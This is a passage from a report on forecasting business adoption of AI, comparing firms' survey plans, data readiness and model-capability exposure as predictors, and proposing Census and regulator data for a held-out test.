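| Late 2025 | About 18% | Over 20% | Just over 21% |
| Early April 2026 | 17–20% | 20–23% | 24.6% |

*Compiled from the Census Bureau, Allen, TechInformed, the U.S. Census Bureau and Kent Applied. The 5% and the 6–7% are estimates from nearby figures. The wording of the question changed between the 2025 rows.*

In autumn 2023, firms' plans predicted AI use no better than assuming no change, because the plans were too high by about as much as the current figure was too low. The plans have been clearly more accurate since then, but firms may be underestimating their use again. By early October 2026, after the period that Highfill and Samuels studied, the share of firms using AI had passed the highest share that had expected to use it when asked in the spring.

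Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, says firms' plans anticipated the acceleration in AI use. The share of firms expecting to use AI started rising in August 2024, and actual use picked up at the beginning of 2025. However, Poleg's program dates the change in actual use to August 2024 as well. If that date is right, plans and use began rising faster at the same time, and the plans did not anticipate the acceleration. Poleg calls the date exploratory and Goldschlag was reading a chart, so it isn't clear whose date is right.

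Industry differences are partly noise. Goldschlag puts the standard error of the sector figures at 1 to 3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between a sector's planned and actual AI use may mean nothing. But some misses fit a pattern. In late 2025, firms in professional services and finance, where use was already high, expected rises of only about 3 points, and TechInformed reports that both sectors underestimated their growth.

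Firms' reasons for adopting AI were a poorer guide than their plans. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives that early adopters gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster where expanding the range of products was a relatively strong motive. But labour's contribution to growth did not clearly fall in industries where firms wanted to automate tasks. The data cover whole industries where most firms didn't use AI, so they could easily have missed a real effect among the users.

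The 2-point figure also compares totals. If 22 firms in a hundred expect to use AI and 22 later do, the totals match even if eight of the firms that planned to use it never did and eight others took their place. Forecasting which firms will adopt requires matching each firm's plan to its own later answer. The two questions also differ slightly, since one covers any use in the coming six months and the other covers the past two weeks.

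Plans also cover only the next six months, and a manager asked about 2030 would mostly be guessing. Data infrastructure changes slowly, so readiness might improve a forecast for several years ahead more than one for next spring.

### The closest published tests

No published study seems to have compared how well data readiness and model capability predict adoption, using organisations or dates held back for testing. Some have come fairly close, mostly by comparing countries.

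Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated AI exposure for 141 countries from the share of workers in each occupation. Exposure alone explained 77% of the differences between countries in Claude use per person, 81% of the differences in their ranking by ChatGPT use, and 61% of the differences in Microsoft's published adoption rates. But the exposure estimates, though based on ratings of what AI can do, mostly reflected the share of white-collar workers, which explained 91% of the differences in exposure. Once the statistical model included that share and national income, adding exposure hardly improved the fit.

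Readiness still needs its own test, because neither income nor office work measures an organization's data. After controlling for income, internet use and region, *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) found that countries with higher exposure used Claude slightly less per person, though a larger share of their use was for work. It also compared exposure with the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, and found that the index and one of the paper's exposure measures each have a correlation of over 0.9 with income per person. Countries that score high on one therefore nearly always score high on the other, so national data can barely show which one predicts adoption better.

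*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI for their jobs. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use it, but the strength of this link varied widely by country and was close to zero in Romania and Portugal. Across the countries, the strength of the link had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of workers who use a computer nearly all the time, and productivity per worker added nothing once Henseke allowed for computer use. We would expect this pattern if capability matters most where people are equipped to use it, which supports including both capability and how well equipped people are in one forecast. But computer use is a weak measure of the state of an employer's records, and the correlation may partly reflect the difficulty of using a chatbot without a computer.

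One of Henseke's models, which combines exposure with workers' skills, workplaces and industries, explains 23% of the variation in who used AI. For this type of model, that means a Brier score 23% lower than if everyone were given the average chance of using AI, about 0.081 instead of 0.105. Henseke calculated this on the same workers used to fit the model, so the model would probably score a little worse on new workers.

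Chatterji and colleagues came closest to a forecast for organisations, because they related companies' software, research and overhead spending up to 2021 to their purchases of ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 and 2025. They didn't set aside any companies to test predictions on, and they didn't measure model capability. They saw use speed up among all groups of customers at once in early 2026, and only a factor shared by all of them could capture that kind of change.

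If researchers had a record of adoption, they could use existing statistical methods to predict which companies adopt AI. *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026), for example, trained two machine-learning classifiers on a large database of companies to identify which ones file trademarks or patents for AI products.

### Data for a proper test

The US Census Bureau may already hold enough data for a first attempt. Allen says its fortnightly survey covers 1.2 million firms and sends each one the questions four or five times a year. The Bureau could compare a firm's plan with its answer about 24 weeks later, and look up what the firm said about its digital records in the 2018 survey, long before ChatGPT. Around 20,000 firms answer each fortnight, and roughly one American employer in ten answered the 2018 survey, so the overlap might be around 10,000 firms. The 2018 question was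 very general, though, and the answers are now eight years old.

*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is a newer source that covers firms' current use of AI, their planned investment and their readiness to use more. If the department surveyed the same firms again in 2027, it could see whether those that called themselves ready had increased their use of AI more than the others. But firms would be rating their own readiness, and a manager who has already decided to buy AI may well feel ready.

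*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) grades large American companies each year on how deeply they use AI. By its count, 11% had built AI deeply into their processes in 2025 and another 10% used it to make or deliver their products, up from 5% for the two groups combined in 2022. A researcher could combine these grades with older company accounts, but there are only about 500 companies, and accounts show software spending rather than the condition of a company's data.

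The test may need more organisations than that. In the British comparison of firms' management, the published models explained about 2% of the variation in who used AI. If adding readiness explained about another 2%, the Brier score would fall from about 0.218 to 0.213. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 800 held-out firms to distinguish a gain that small from chance, and about twice as many to be fairly sure of detecting it.

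Grading each organisation's data directly for one task might well predict AI adoption better than a survey answer does. To test this, a water regulator could send inspectors to 2,000 water companies to check whether each has pressure readings, whether its repair records match its pipes, and whether anyone wrote down why each pipe burst. The regulator would also ask each company about its management and plans, then check two years later which ones were using AI to choose pipes for inspection. At two days per company, the grading would take about 18 years of one person's work, which is a lot for an academic but modest for a national regulator.
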